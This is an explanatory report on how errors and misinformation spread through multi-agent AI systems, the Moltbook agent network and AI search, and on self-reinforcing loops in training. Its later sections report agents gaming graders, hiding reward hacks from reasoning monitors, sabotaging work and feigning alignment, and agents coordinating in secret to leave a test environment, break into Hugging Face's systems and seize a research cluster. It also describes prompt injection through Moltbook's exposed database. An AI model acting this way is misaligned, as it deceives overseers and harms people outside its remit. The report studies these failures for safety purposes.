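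In five of the frameworks, the false notice reached every agent in every run. In LangChain, it reached 89 percent of agents on average. The notice reached every agent even in some teams where one agent's job was to review the others' work. In the shared conversations, nearly all agents adopted it within three messages.

Where the error started mattered at least as much as the model suggests. Adoption was 100 percent in both CrewAI and LangGraph when the manager received the notice, but 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph when a worker received it. If only that worker in a team of four held the claim, adoption would be 25 percent, so in many runs even the worker apparently did not use the notice in its output. A manager that calls on one worker at a time may never call on the mistaken one.

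These results apply more to errors in instructions than to ordinary slips. Agents are built to follow their standing instructions, so a false notice there carries more authority than another agent's mistake. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message instead, it rarely reached the finished work. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7 percent of runs. Claims that the researchers had made to look credible, however, reached the finished work in most runs in every framework except CrewAI.

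### When errors shrink

A later agent may also notice a mistake and fix it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 short chains of agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. In the main experiment, the models produced the errors themselves. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for lack of factual support. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

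They also traced individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35.2 percent and made another 19.4 percent less wrong, while 21.3 percent were errors that survived unchanged and only 7.3 percent got worse. But agents deleted 11.4 percent of claims and spoiled or needlessly removed a further 3.8 percent that had been correct. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents, so some of the improvement came from saying less. A single agent working from retrieved documents had higher factual accuracy, 0.815, although more of its claims lacked support than in the three-agent chains.

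The choice of models explains another part of the improvement. LLaMA-3-70B's average score matches the third agent's to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's matches the average for the first agents. The main experiment must therefore have used a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B, the model with the best score, last. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last. Access to earlier answers therefore lowered the same model's score by 0.08 or 0.09, a little more than half of the 0.15 reported for the whole chain.

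Errors are unlikely to spread in chains like these because every agent sees the original question, knows something about the topic and has the job of improving the answer. By contrast, an agent told that a data source has moved usually has nothing to check the notice against. In the model, β is lower and δ is higher for a team that answers questions than for one that passes on such notices, even if both teams have the same structure.

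An error also does more damage when all the agents receive it directly. Yu and colleagues planted factual errors in question-answering teams, using three Qwen models and six workflows. An error given to a single agent lowered the accuracy of the final answer by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. An error in the material that all the agents received lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Even the largest model lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the workflow. These larger losses resemble correlated failure more than a cascade. Anyone investigating a team's error should probably check what all the agents read before tracing how the agents influenced one another.

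### Whether more connections help

Connecting agents has an obvious benefit, since an agent that reads many independent answers can go with the majority. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, weigh this benefit against the risk of spreading errors. In the simplest version of their model, a false claim starts to spread when

qτρ(A) > 1

Here q is the share of exposed agents that adopt the claim, and τ is the exposure each link provides while an agent keeps repeating the claim.

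Their example has 32 agents, each of which is right 65 percent of the time on its own. To be right 90 percent of the time by majority vote, an agent must read at least 16 others. If τ is 0.12 and a third of exposed agents adopt a false claim, each agent can read up to 24 others before errors start to spread, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If two thirds adopt it, qτρ(A) is already 1.28 with 16 connections, so no network is both accurate enough and safe.

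The calculation assumes that the agents' own mistakes are independent, but agents built on similar models share many of their mistakes. The panel of nine AI judges, for example, was worth only about two independent votes. Such a team might never reach 90 percent by voting, however many connections it had, and those connections would still increase the risk of spreading errors.

The risk also depends on whether a new connection weakens the existing ones. In a shared conversation, every member receives each message in full, so each new member adds exposure. If an agent instead has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers, each new reader weakens the other links. Niu and colleagues prove that in this case, if all agents are equally susceptible, the number of connections does not affect whether a claim starts to spread. It can still affect how far the claim spreads.

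They also ran a small experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3, one of which started with a false answer to a fictional question. When each agent had two neighbours, an average of 0.67 of them adopted the false answer. The average rose to 1.33 with four neighbours and 1.67 with five, so a third of the exposed neighbours adopted it in each network. In the runs that continued to the end, the false answer reached 20 percent of the other agents in the sparsest network and 33 percent in both denser ones.

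The constant third resulted from the experiment's design. Each agent saw a reliability rating for its own source and a rating of 0.80 for the neighbour's false report. Two of the six private ratings were below 0.80, and grok-4.3 followed the higher rating in all 420 decisions. The experiment tested whether grok-4.3 could compare two numbers, and does not estimate how often it would accept another agent's ordinary mistake. It does illustrate how a claim can start to spread and then stop, because the agents with better sources of their own never adopted it and each agent decided only once. In Xie and colleagues' model, every agent is equally susceptible and faces the claim again each round, so nearly all of them eventually adopt it.

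### Why late correction is harder

Suppose the grant team discovers the real deadline after an hour. If the wrong date appears only in one agent's note, that agent can correct it. But if other agents have already used the date to build a work plan, a budget schedule and a set of invitations, correcting the note leaves those documents wrong. Because they are consistent with one another, an agent that reads them may decide that the correction is the mistake.

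Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia. They counted how many rounds of work the error had contaminated before somebody intervened. The average was 1.0 rounds when the intervention came at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth, and 3.9 at the sixth. The amount of contaminated work would be expected to increase with time, so these figures don't show that agents resist a late correction more than an early one.

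Records of failed runs offer more direct evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failures of six multi-agent systems, using Anthropic's Claude to read each record in full. Nobody had planted the errors. The typical error entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and the typical gap between an error and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the failures, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the failures, but none of the responses removed the error.

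The researchers studied only failed runs, so they cannot say how often agents catch a mistake in time and finish the job. Still, the agents in these runs had plenty of time to correct the mistake, and usually had the evidence to do so.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting its memory would have removed the false belief that it had asked Alex, but not the changed name on the account. Restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures.

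### Checking claims on the way

If agents don't reliably correct one another, a separate program can check what they send. Xie and colleagues built one that intercepts each message, splits it into claims, and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The program accepts claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for the message to be rewritten. After a limited number of failed attempts, it drops the claim and delivers the rest of the message.

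Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. In the fastest mode, the program passes them on with a warning that they are unverified. In the strictest mode, it checks all of them against outside evidence, using GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base the researchers built. An intermediate mode checks only claims from influential agents, such as managers and summarisers. This is sensible when checking capacity is limited, because a manager's errors spread much further.

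The researchers tested the program on three frameworks and report that it kept the false claim out of the finished work in an average of 89 percent of runs in its fastest mode and 94 percent in its strictest. Asking agents to review their own messages before sending them achieved only 32 percent. But the averages include plain false claims, which seldom spread anyway. For claims the researchers had made to look credible, the fastest mode succeeded in about 86 percent of runs, and its worst result was 58 percent, on LangGraph.

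The program had to block messages to be effective. When it could detect false claims but not hold messages back, it protected 3.1 percent of runs, compared with 2.2 percent without any program. A rival method that judged whole messages kept the false claim out of 79 percent of runs, but only 11 percent produced a usable result, because it also blocked much of the legitimate work. Checking individual claims kept most of the work intact but took more processing, with the strictest mode using about 58,000 tokens (word fragments) for each safe result, compared with 13,000 for self-review.

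A checker that removes messages also needs to be right fairly often. Gong and colleagues found that removing a wrong message helped the agent that would have received it, but removing a correct one lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. For the checker to do more good than harm, about 66 percent of the messages it removed would have to be wrong in a task that involved writing database queries, and about 94 percent in a set of multi-step questions. A company whose agents discuss facts that no reference source contains may struggle to reach either figure.

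The program built by Xie and colleagues mostly works by slowing the spread of errors. On LangGraph, its fastest mode reduced the estimated β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that had adopted the false claim by the end fell from 80 percent to 18 percent. But the estimated δ was zero, so βρ(A) was still greater than δ and the claim was still spreading. The job ended before the claim had spread very far, but a team of agents that runs for weeks would give it more time to spread.

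## How misinformation spreads through agent networks and to people

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people may watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on January 28, 2026. The experiments on error cascades used small teams of agents working on tasks set by researchers, whereas Moltbook is far larger and its agents have no common task. It is a natural experiment only in a loose sense because it has no control group, but researchers have collected millions of its posts and comments, which agents could read and answer.

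### How agents came to Moltbook

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Yue's emails. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer and connects a language model to email, calendars and messaging apps. A scheduler called the heartbeat starts the agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist, so the agent can act without being asked.

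*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how Moltbook uses the heartbeat. The owner installs an instruction file that has the agent add Moltbook to its checklist. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Agents ignored a suggestion to upvote good posts until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Whoever controlled the downloaded file could therefore change what thousands of agents did at once, without any agent influencing another.

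Sign-ups grew quickly. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, cite more than 1.5 million by February 2, and a screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows a homepage counter above 2.8 million. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that far fewer agents, 184,909, had posted or commented by October 6. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that.

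### The exposed database

Within days of the launch, the cloud security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change everything in Moltbook's database. The database held 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* explains that an intruder could post as any agent, including the most popular ones, and edit existing posts. The intruder could also have planted prompt injections, text written so that an agent reading it treats it as orders. To spread a falsehood, an intruder could have added it to a post that other agents had already upvoted.

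The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to "just a human with a script", as Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

The people who ran the site were responsible for the security hole. Schlicht said he "didn't write one line of code" for Moltbook and had directed an AI assistant to build it. Even if the assistant made the mistake, Schlicht and his colleagues put the site online without finding it. They closed the hole within hours of Wiz's warning. The site was offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and owners had to reconnect their agents.

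The episode did little visible harm to anyone's career. In March, Meta bought Moltbook, which is still running, for an undisclosed sum. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division where Yue works. Steinberger had announced in February that he would move to OpenAI, leaving OpenClaw to a new foundation.

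### Harmful posts and propaganda

*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) cites Jiang and colleagues, who judged 27 percent of 44,000 Moltbook posts harmful. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed a similar share of the Moltbook items they examined, 27.6 percent, as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and traced a fifth of those to ten authors. Neither figure measures misinformation, since both could include threats that make no false claim and leave out posts that merely get a date wrong. Estimating how much misinformation Moltbook held would require checking a sample of its claims against the facts.

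Jose and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify political propaganda in 673,127 posts by AI agents. Two experts also labelled a sample of 800 posts, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The model labelled 1 percent of all posts, and 42 percent of the political ones, as propaganda. Only 1,402 of roughly 94,000 agents had posted any propaganda, and ten agents wrote 24 percent of it.

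The replies give a rough idea of whether political propaganda spread. Among posts with comments, political propaganda posts received about eight comments each, 6.6 percent of which were also political propaganda. Posts that were neither political nor propaganda received about seven each, 2.1 percent of which were political propaganda. That is about 0.53 propaganda comments per propaganda post and 0.15 per ordinary post, so a propaganda post added at most about 0.4 propaganda comments.

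Propaganda can sustain itself through replies only if each item produces at least one more. It fell well short of that, even when the many posts that nobody answered were excluded. The calculation does not include agents that read a post and later repeated its message in their own posts, which the researchers did not trace.

### Upvotes, personas and hostility

Agents might also spread falsehoods if they learned to post whatever other agents rewarded. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents through Moltbook's first month and concluded that they "respond strongly to social rewards". Among about 45,000 agents, the most popular made about 60 percent of their posts after their most upvoted post, compared with about 35 percent for agents in the middle of the popularity ranking.

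Chance alone would produce similar figures for most of these agents. If each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be its most popular, the average share of posts that come after the most popular one is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 33 percent for an agent with three posts and 45 percent for an agent with ten. Only the most popular agents clearly exceed these shares, and timing could explain why. Price and colleagues found that the earliest quarter of agents averaged 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter. If upvotes were easiest to get in the first days, an agent's most popular post would tend to be an early one, and most of its posts would come later whether or not the upvotes had encouraged it to keep posting.

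Feng and colleagues also compared posts with each agent's persona, the short description of its character and interests. After an agent's most popular post, average similarity to the persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256, with declines for 71 percent of the 9,214 agents they could test. They attribute this drift to social rewards. But 57 percent of the posts in their data were templates for minting a token called mbc-20, and most of those appeared on or after February 9. An agent that introduced itself as a poet in January and switched to minting tokens in February would count as drifting even if it had received no upvotes.

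Hostility clustered within threads. When a post attacked another agent, 13.7 percent of the comments under it were hostile too, compared with 3.6 percent under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, the hostile share of later comments rose from 11.1 to 25.9 percent. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, though a divisive subject could provoke both the first attack and the later ones. Most hostile comments received no reply, and most replies to the rest were neutral.

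### The missing epidemic threshold

De Marzo and colleagues write that the structure of Moltbook's network means there is "no epidemic threshold for information spreading", so misinformation can persist indefinitely and reach every agent through hubs, the few agents with very many connections. Their claim rests on a result from *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*, a 2001 paper by the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani.

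The result is about an infection that people can catch again after recovering. For a false claim, the adoption probability β takes the place of infection and the correction rate δ that of recovery. Where contacts are random, the claim keeps spreading if

β/δ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

Here k is an agent's number of contacts, ⟨k⟩ is the average of k, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of k². The condition is the same as the one for error cascades, with ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ in place of the spectral radius.

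Hubs raise ⟨k²⟩ sharply because each agent's number of contacts is squared. If every agent has six contacts, the threshold is 6/36, or about 0.17. If 98 percent of agents have four contacts and 2 percent have 104, the average is still six, but ⟨k²⟩ rises from 36 to 232 and the threshold drops to about 0.026. In a scale-free network, the share of agents with k contacts falls in proportion to k^−γ. When γ is between 2 and 3, larger hubs appear as the network grows, so ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit and the threshold approaches zero.

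The threshold spreading rate, below which a claim dies out, reaches zero only in an infinite network. For a scale-free network of 185,000 agents with a degree exponent of γ = 3 and an average of six contacts per agent, the standard approximation gives a threshold of about 0.055. That is a third of the value for a network without hubs, but a claim that agents seldom repeat would still die out.

A claim can also persist without reaching everyone. In the infinite version of the same network, a claim with β/δ = 0.05 never disappears, yet only about 0.25 percent of agents hold it at any one time.

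The result also assumes that a hub passes the claim to each contact as readily as an agent with few contacts does. Posts on Moltbook lose their audience quickly. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a ten-hour-old post attracts new comments at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post.

It isn't clear that contacts between agents on Moltbook are scale-free. De Marzo and colleagues measured comments per post, posts per community and subscribers per community, but not how many agents read a given agent. For comments per post, they found that a pure power law fits the tail only during the launch. Over eight months, a lognormal curve fits better, and ⟨k²⟩ is finite for a lognormal. If contacts followed the same curve, the threshold would stay above zero however large the network grew.

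A hub spreads a claim widely only if it both reads many agents and has many readers. In a sample of 192,410 comments, Price and colleagues found that only about 1 percent of commenting links between agents went both ways, and that none of the top 20 commenters was among the top 20 recipients of comments. One exception to this pattern was eudaemon_0, which received comments from 423 other agents and commented on the posts of 401, so it could have relayed many claims. Agents also read posts without commenting, so these data understate how many agents each one could have influenced.

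A structural result of this kind describes how easily something could spread if agents passed it on often enough. To observe an epidemic, researchers would have to pick a false claim, establish which agents saw it, and compare how often those agents repeated it with how often agents that hadn't seen it produced it. De Marzo and colleagues did not track any false claim, and their remark about misinformation is one sentence in the paper's discussion.

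The token-minting template is the nearest thing to an epidemic in the Moltbook data. On February 9, agents published 356,389 such posts, 96 percent of that day's total. This shows how fast one kind of text can fill the site, but an owner with hundreds of accounts could have scripted much of it without any agent copying another.

### People behind the agents

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the heartbeat to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous. An agent left to its scheduler should post at more regular intervals than one that a person keeps prompting. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 54.8 percent had a ratio above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence, and 15.3 percent had a ratio below 0.5, which suggests autonomy. Li also looked for the origins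 of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The method is rough because an agent's posts would also be irregular if its owner closed the laptop running it at night. Li's main check uses the shutdown in February. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent were irregular posters, compared with 36.9 percent overall. One would expect this if people were reconnecting the agents they were steering. But elsewhere Li writes that the regular agents resumed first because they didn't need reconnecting. These accounts contradict each other, so the shutdown is weaker evidence for the method than it first appears.

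Human influence is a strong objection to stories about agents inventing religions, but it matters less for misinformation, because a rumour that a person plants can still spread among agents. How readily agents pass on what they read matters more, and the evidence on this from Moltbook is mostly reassuring.

Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. In 85.6 percent of conversations no reply received a reply, and 91.4 percent of authors never returned to their own threads. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a similar pattern in Moltbook's first three and a half days, with agents mostly reacting in parallel to the same posts. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger discussions went a little deeper. Threads with at least 25 comments usually had some nesting, with a median depth of three. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*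 (2026) found that agents changed little through interaction, which casts doubt on the idea that upvotes were reshaping their personas.

The agents did little to correct one another either. Of the 6.7 million comments, only 1,084 received any downvotes. The low rate of contagion may therefore be due more to inattention than to good judgement. Agents that read more closely might catch more errors but also spread more of them.

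### Errors in AI search and news answers

Falsehoods reach people mainly through chatbots and search engines that summarise the open web, and agents now write some of its content. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft et al., 2026) points out that Moltbook is publicly indexed and that its posts may end up in the training data of later models.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest audit of news answers, came out in October 2025. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, at 31 percent, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. The 20 percent figure is a better guide than the 45 percent to how often a reader would have come away with a false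 belief. The companies have since replaced the models that were tested.

A search summary can mislead people who never chose to consult an AI system, because it appears above the links they were looking for. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said such patients need the opposite, because many struggle to maintain their weight. Everyone who asks a similar question may see a similar answer, so one error can be repeated many times, as with the shared flaws in GPT-4o and Waymo's cars. Google can also withdraw the answer centrally once somebody notices the error.

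### Planted falsehoods

Propagandists can try to put falsehoods where chatbots will find them. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people visit the sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

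Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, their audit of four chatbots. About 5 percent of answers repeated pro-Kremlin disinformation, and 8 percent cited the network. The two audits used different kinds of prompts. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already promoting, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They call such a gap a data void, and doubt that the network had manipulated the models in any deeper way.

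The journalist Thomas Germain showed in February 2026 how little work it takes to fill such a void. He published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. No other page covered the subject to contradict him, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating his claim.

Few people ask about subjects that nobody has written about, which limits how many people a falsehood planted there can reach. But those who do ask may care a lot about the answer. A patient looking up a rare supplement, or a voter checking on a school board candidate, could easily be relying on a single page.

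### Coordinated AI accounts

A campaign can also reach people directly through many accounts that pose as ordinary users. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that AI agents could coordinate such accounts, give each its own personality, and adjust their messages according to what works. People might then believe that most others hold a view when they don't. The article is mainly a forecast, not a measurement of existing swarms.

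An unauthorised experiment gives some idea of how persuasive single AI-run accounts can be. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had such accounts post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. According to a draft of the results, the comments changed minds several times as often as human ones. The researchers decided not to publish after protests that the forum's members had never consented. The success rate would probably be lower elsewhere, because the forum's members ask to hear opposing arguments.

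A cruder case occurred on Moltbook, where four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on February 5. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a common script. Their share of comments fell to 0.5 percent after Moltbook stepped in. Writing so many comments doesn't mean the accounts had much influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3 percent of comments on the site received no upvotes.

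### How much cheap misinformation matters

The best-known sceptical argument, made in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), starts from the difference between producing text and getting people to read it. The paper considers the fears that generative AI will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each person.

On quantity, they argue that supply already far exceeded demand. Most people see little misinformation, and a small group with strong prior views consumes most of it. More supply has little effect on that group, which already has plenty, or on everyone else, who aren't looking for it. On quality, they point out that crude methods, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph, already work well enough. On tailoring, they cite evidence that targeted political messages have small effects, and note that a tailored message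 still has to reach its target.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, found little sign that AI-generated content had changed the results of the 2024 elections, an early test of its influence, even though many commentators had predicted a flood of it. Small effects would be hard to detect in a national vote, so this finding is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

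*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a website with ties to a Russian propaganda operation before and after it began using OpenAI's models. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI therefore made articles cheaper to produce without making them less persuasive. The study did not show that more people read the site, and Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that producing more misinformation leads more people to read it.

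Conversation is harder to fit into their argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The researchers paid people to take part, so the experiment measured how persuasive the models were once they already had people's attention.

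A false article has to compete for readers, but a false answer from a chatbot or search summary reaches someone who asked for it and wants to use it. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is therefore convincing about bot farms and propaganda sites but much weaker about wrong answers to sincere questions. An agent that looks something up for its owner may even book a flight or send a payment based on a false claim before the owner has read it.

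## How AI behaviour reinforces itself

AI behaviour reinforces itself when each occurrence makes another more likely. This differs from an error spreading, since a false claim can pass through a hundred agents without making the original mistake more likely to recur. Three kinds of loop can cause self-reinforcement.

In a reward loop, training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, such as copying a hidden answer. In a peer loop, agents can pick up goals and habits from one another's messages. In a data loop, developers train new models on text that older models wrote.

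### How much a loop multiplies

Suppose each instance of a behaviour causes g further instances on average. One instance then causes g more, those cause g² more, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total is

total = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

At g = 0.8, the total is five times the first push. Small changes in g matter most when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the total by only an eighth, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

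If g is 1 or more, the total number of cases has no limit. With g = 1.2, one case becomes 26 after ten rounds and 187 after twenty. Growth ends only when something saturates, for instance when most agents already behave that way. If a share x of agents already do, and new cases influence agents at random, the effective value of g is g(1 − x). With g = 2, the number of new cases per round starts to shrink once half the agents behave that way.

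Error cascades fit the same formula. In Xie and colleagues' model, an agent holds a false claim for 1/δ rounds on average and passes it to about βρ(A) others in each round, so g is βρ(A)/δ. For political propaganda on Moltbook, g was at most about 0.4. If comments drew replies at the same rate as posts, a post and all the replies that followed from it would total no more than 1.7 items on average.

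The formula also helps in comparing remedies. Halving the number of first instances halves the total, while lowering g from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts it by four fifths. Deleting accumulated instances changes neither g nor the number of first instances, so they can build up again. The cases below don't include measured values of g, and in practice g changes over time, so the formula is more useful for examining what drives a loop than for forecasting its size.

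### What training rewards

The GPT-4o update became sycophantic through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that score well. Graders, the programs that score the attempts, often check the result but not the method, so a shortcut that passes the check scores as well as honest work.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1 percent of attempts, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 1.5 because the shortcut scores better. The rate rises to 7 percent after five rounds, 37 percent after ten and 97 percent after twenty. A reviewer who read 50 attempts at the start would have a 60 percent chance of seeing no shortcuts.

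How strongly training favours a shortcut depends on how well honest work scores. If honest attempts pass 80 percent of the time and a shortcut passes 90 percent, the shortcut has a small advantage. On a task that nobody can solve honestly, only shortcuts can pass, so training strongly favours any shortcut that sometimes works.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives two examples from training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a weakness in the set-up to copy the original and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and also received a reward.

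OpenAI later searched the reasoning that models had written during training. It found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the incident. The reward loop is a likely explanation, because OpenAI had rewarded the behaviour. But the rise alone doesn't show that the rewards caused it, since a model also becomes more able to probe as it trains.

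Penalising every shortcut wouldn't work, because developers want some of them. For example, a programmer who finds a ready-made function instead of writing one saves time. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it finds is mundane, such as looking up an answer on a public website, and that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed.

### A penalty on the wrong target

An obvious remedy is to read a model's reasoning and penalise it for planning to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

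*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

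If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the problem got worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the extra hacking, which training might have produced anyway. The run was also small and did not contribute to any product. Google gives the run as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

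A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalise its content. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues (2026) used a common training penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The models learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. Reading the reasoning is still useful, since most of the hacks in Google's run were stated openly, but a developer can't treat reasoning that doesn't mention a hack as proof of good behaviour.

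### Whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour

The reward loop is more dangerous if learning to cheat on tests leads a model to misbehave elsewhere, as researchers at Anthropic reported. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises their experiment, in which models that learned to reward hack went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developer's aims. Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable there, which kept the habit from spreading to other situations.

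In a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Black and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models of between 7 and 120 billion parameters. Reward hacking appeared consistently, but the wider misbehaviour was serious in some tests and absent in others, and it varied between models and runs.

Attempts to detect a deeper change in what models pursue have also had mixed results. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a method for finding "reward seekers", models that put their grader's preferences ahead of the task itself. They used invented documents to teach a model that its grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as users or the law, preferred something else. They then compared versions of the model with different amounts of reinforcement learning to see whose preferences each followed. vigji (2026) tried the method on the open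 model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not reproduce the result. This suggests that the outcome depends on how a developer trains the model, though one replication on one model doesn't refute the original.

Better measurements may settle some of this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers have already acted on weaker evidence. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning after examining what the training data taught its models.

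### From one note to 1,200 agents

The Hugging Face incident combined the reward loop with a peer loop. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

The incident began on May 12, when an agent in a training run could not reach a protein database it needed. It left a note on an internal software service asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but others found the note and added their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report give the following sequence.

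| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One agent left a note asking for a file | Nothing recorded |
| Around May 26 | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw examples of both |
| June 27 | Agents probed the internal network | Staff traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | Heavy use by agents caused an outage | Staff repaired the service, which wiped the board, and resumed testing |
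| July 8 | Agents built a new message board | Nothing recorded |
| July 11–13 | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Nothing recorded |
| July 19–21 | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led staff to stop the tests, trace the intrusion and disclose it |

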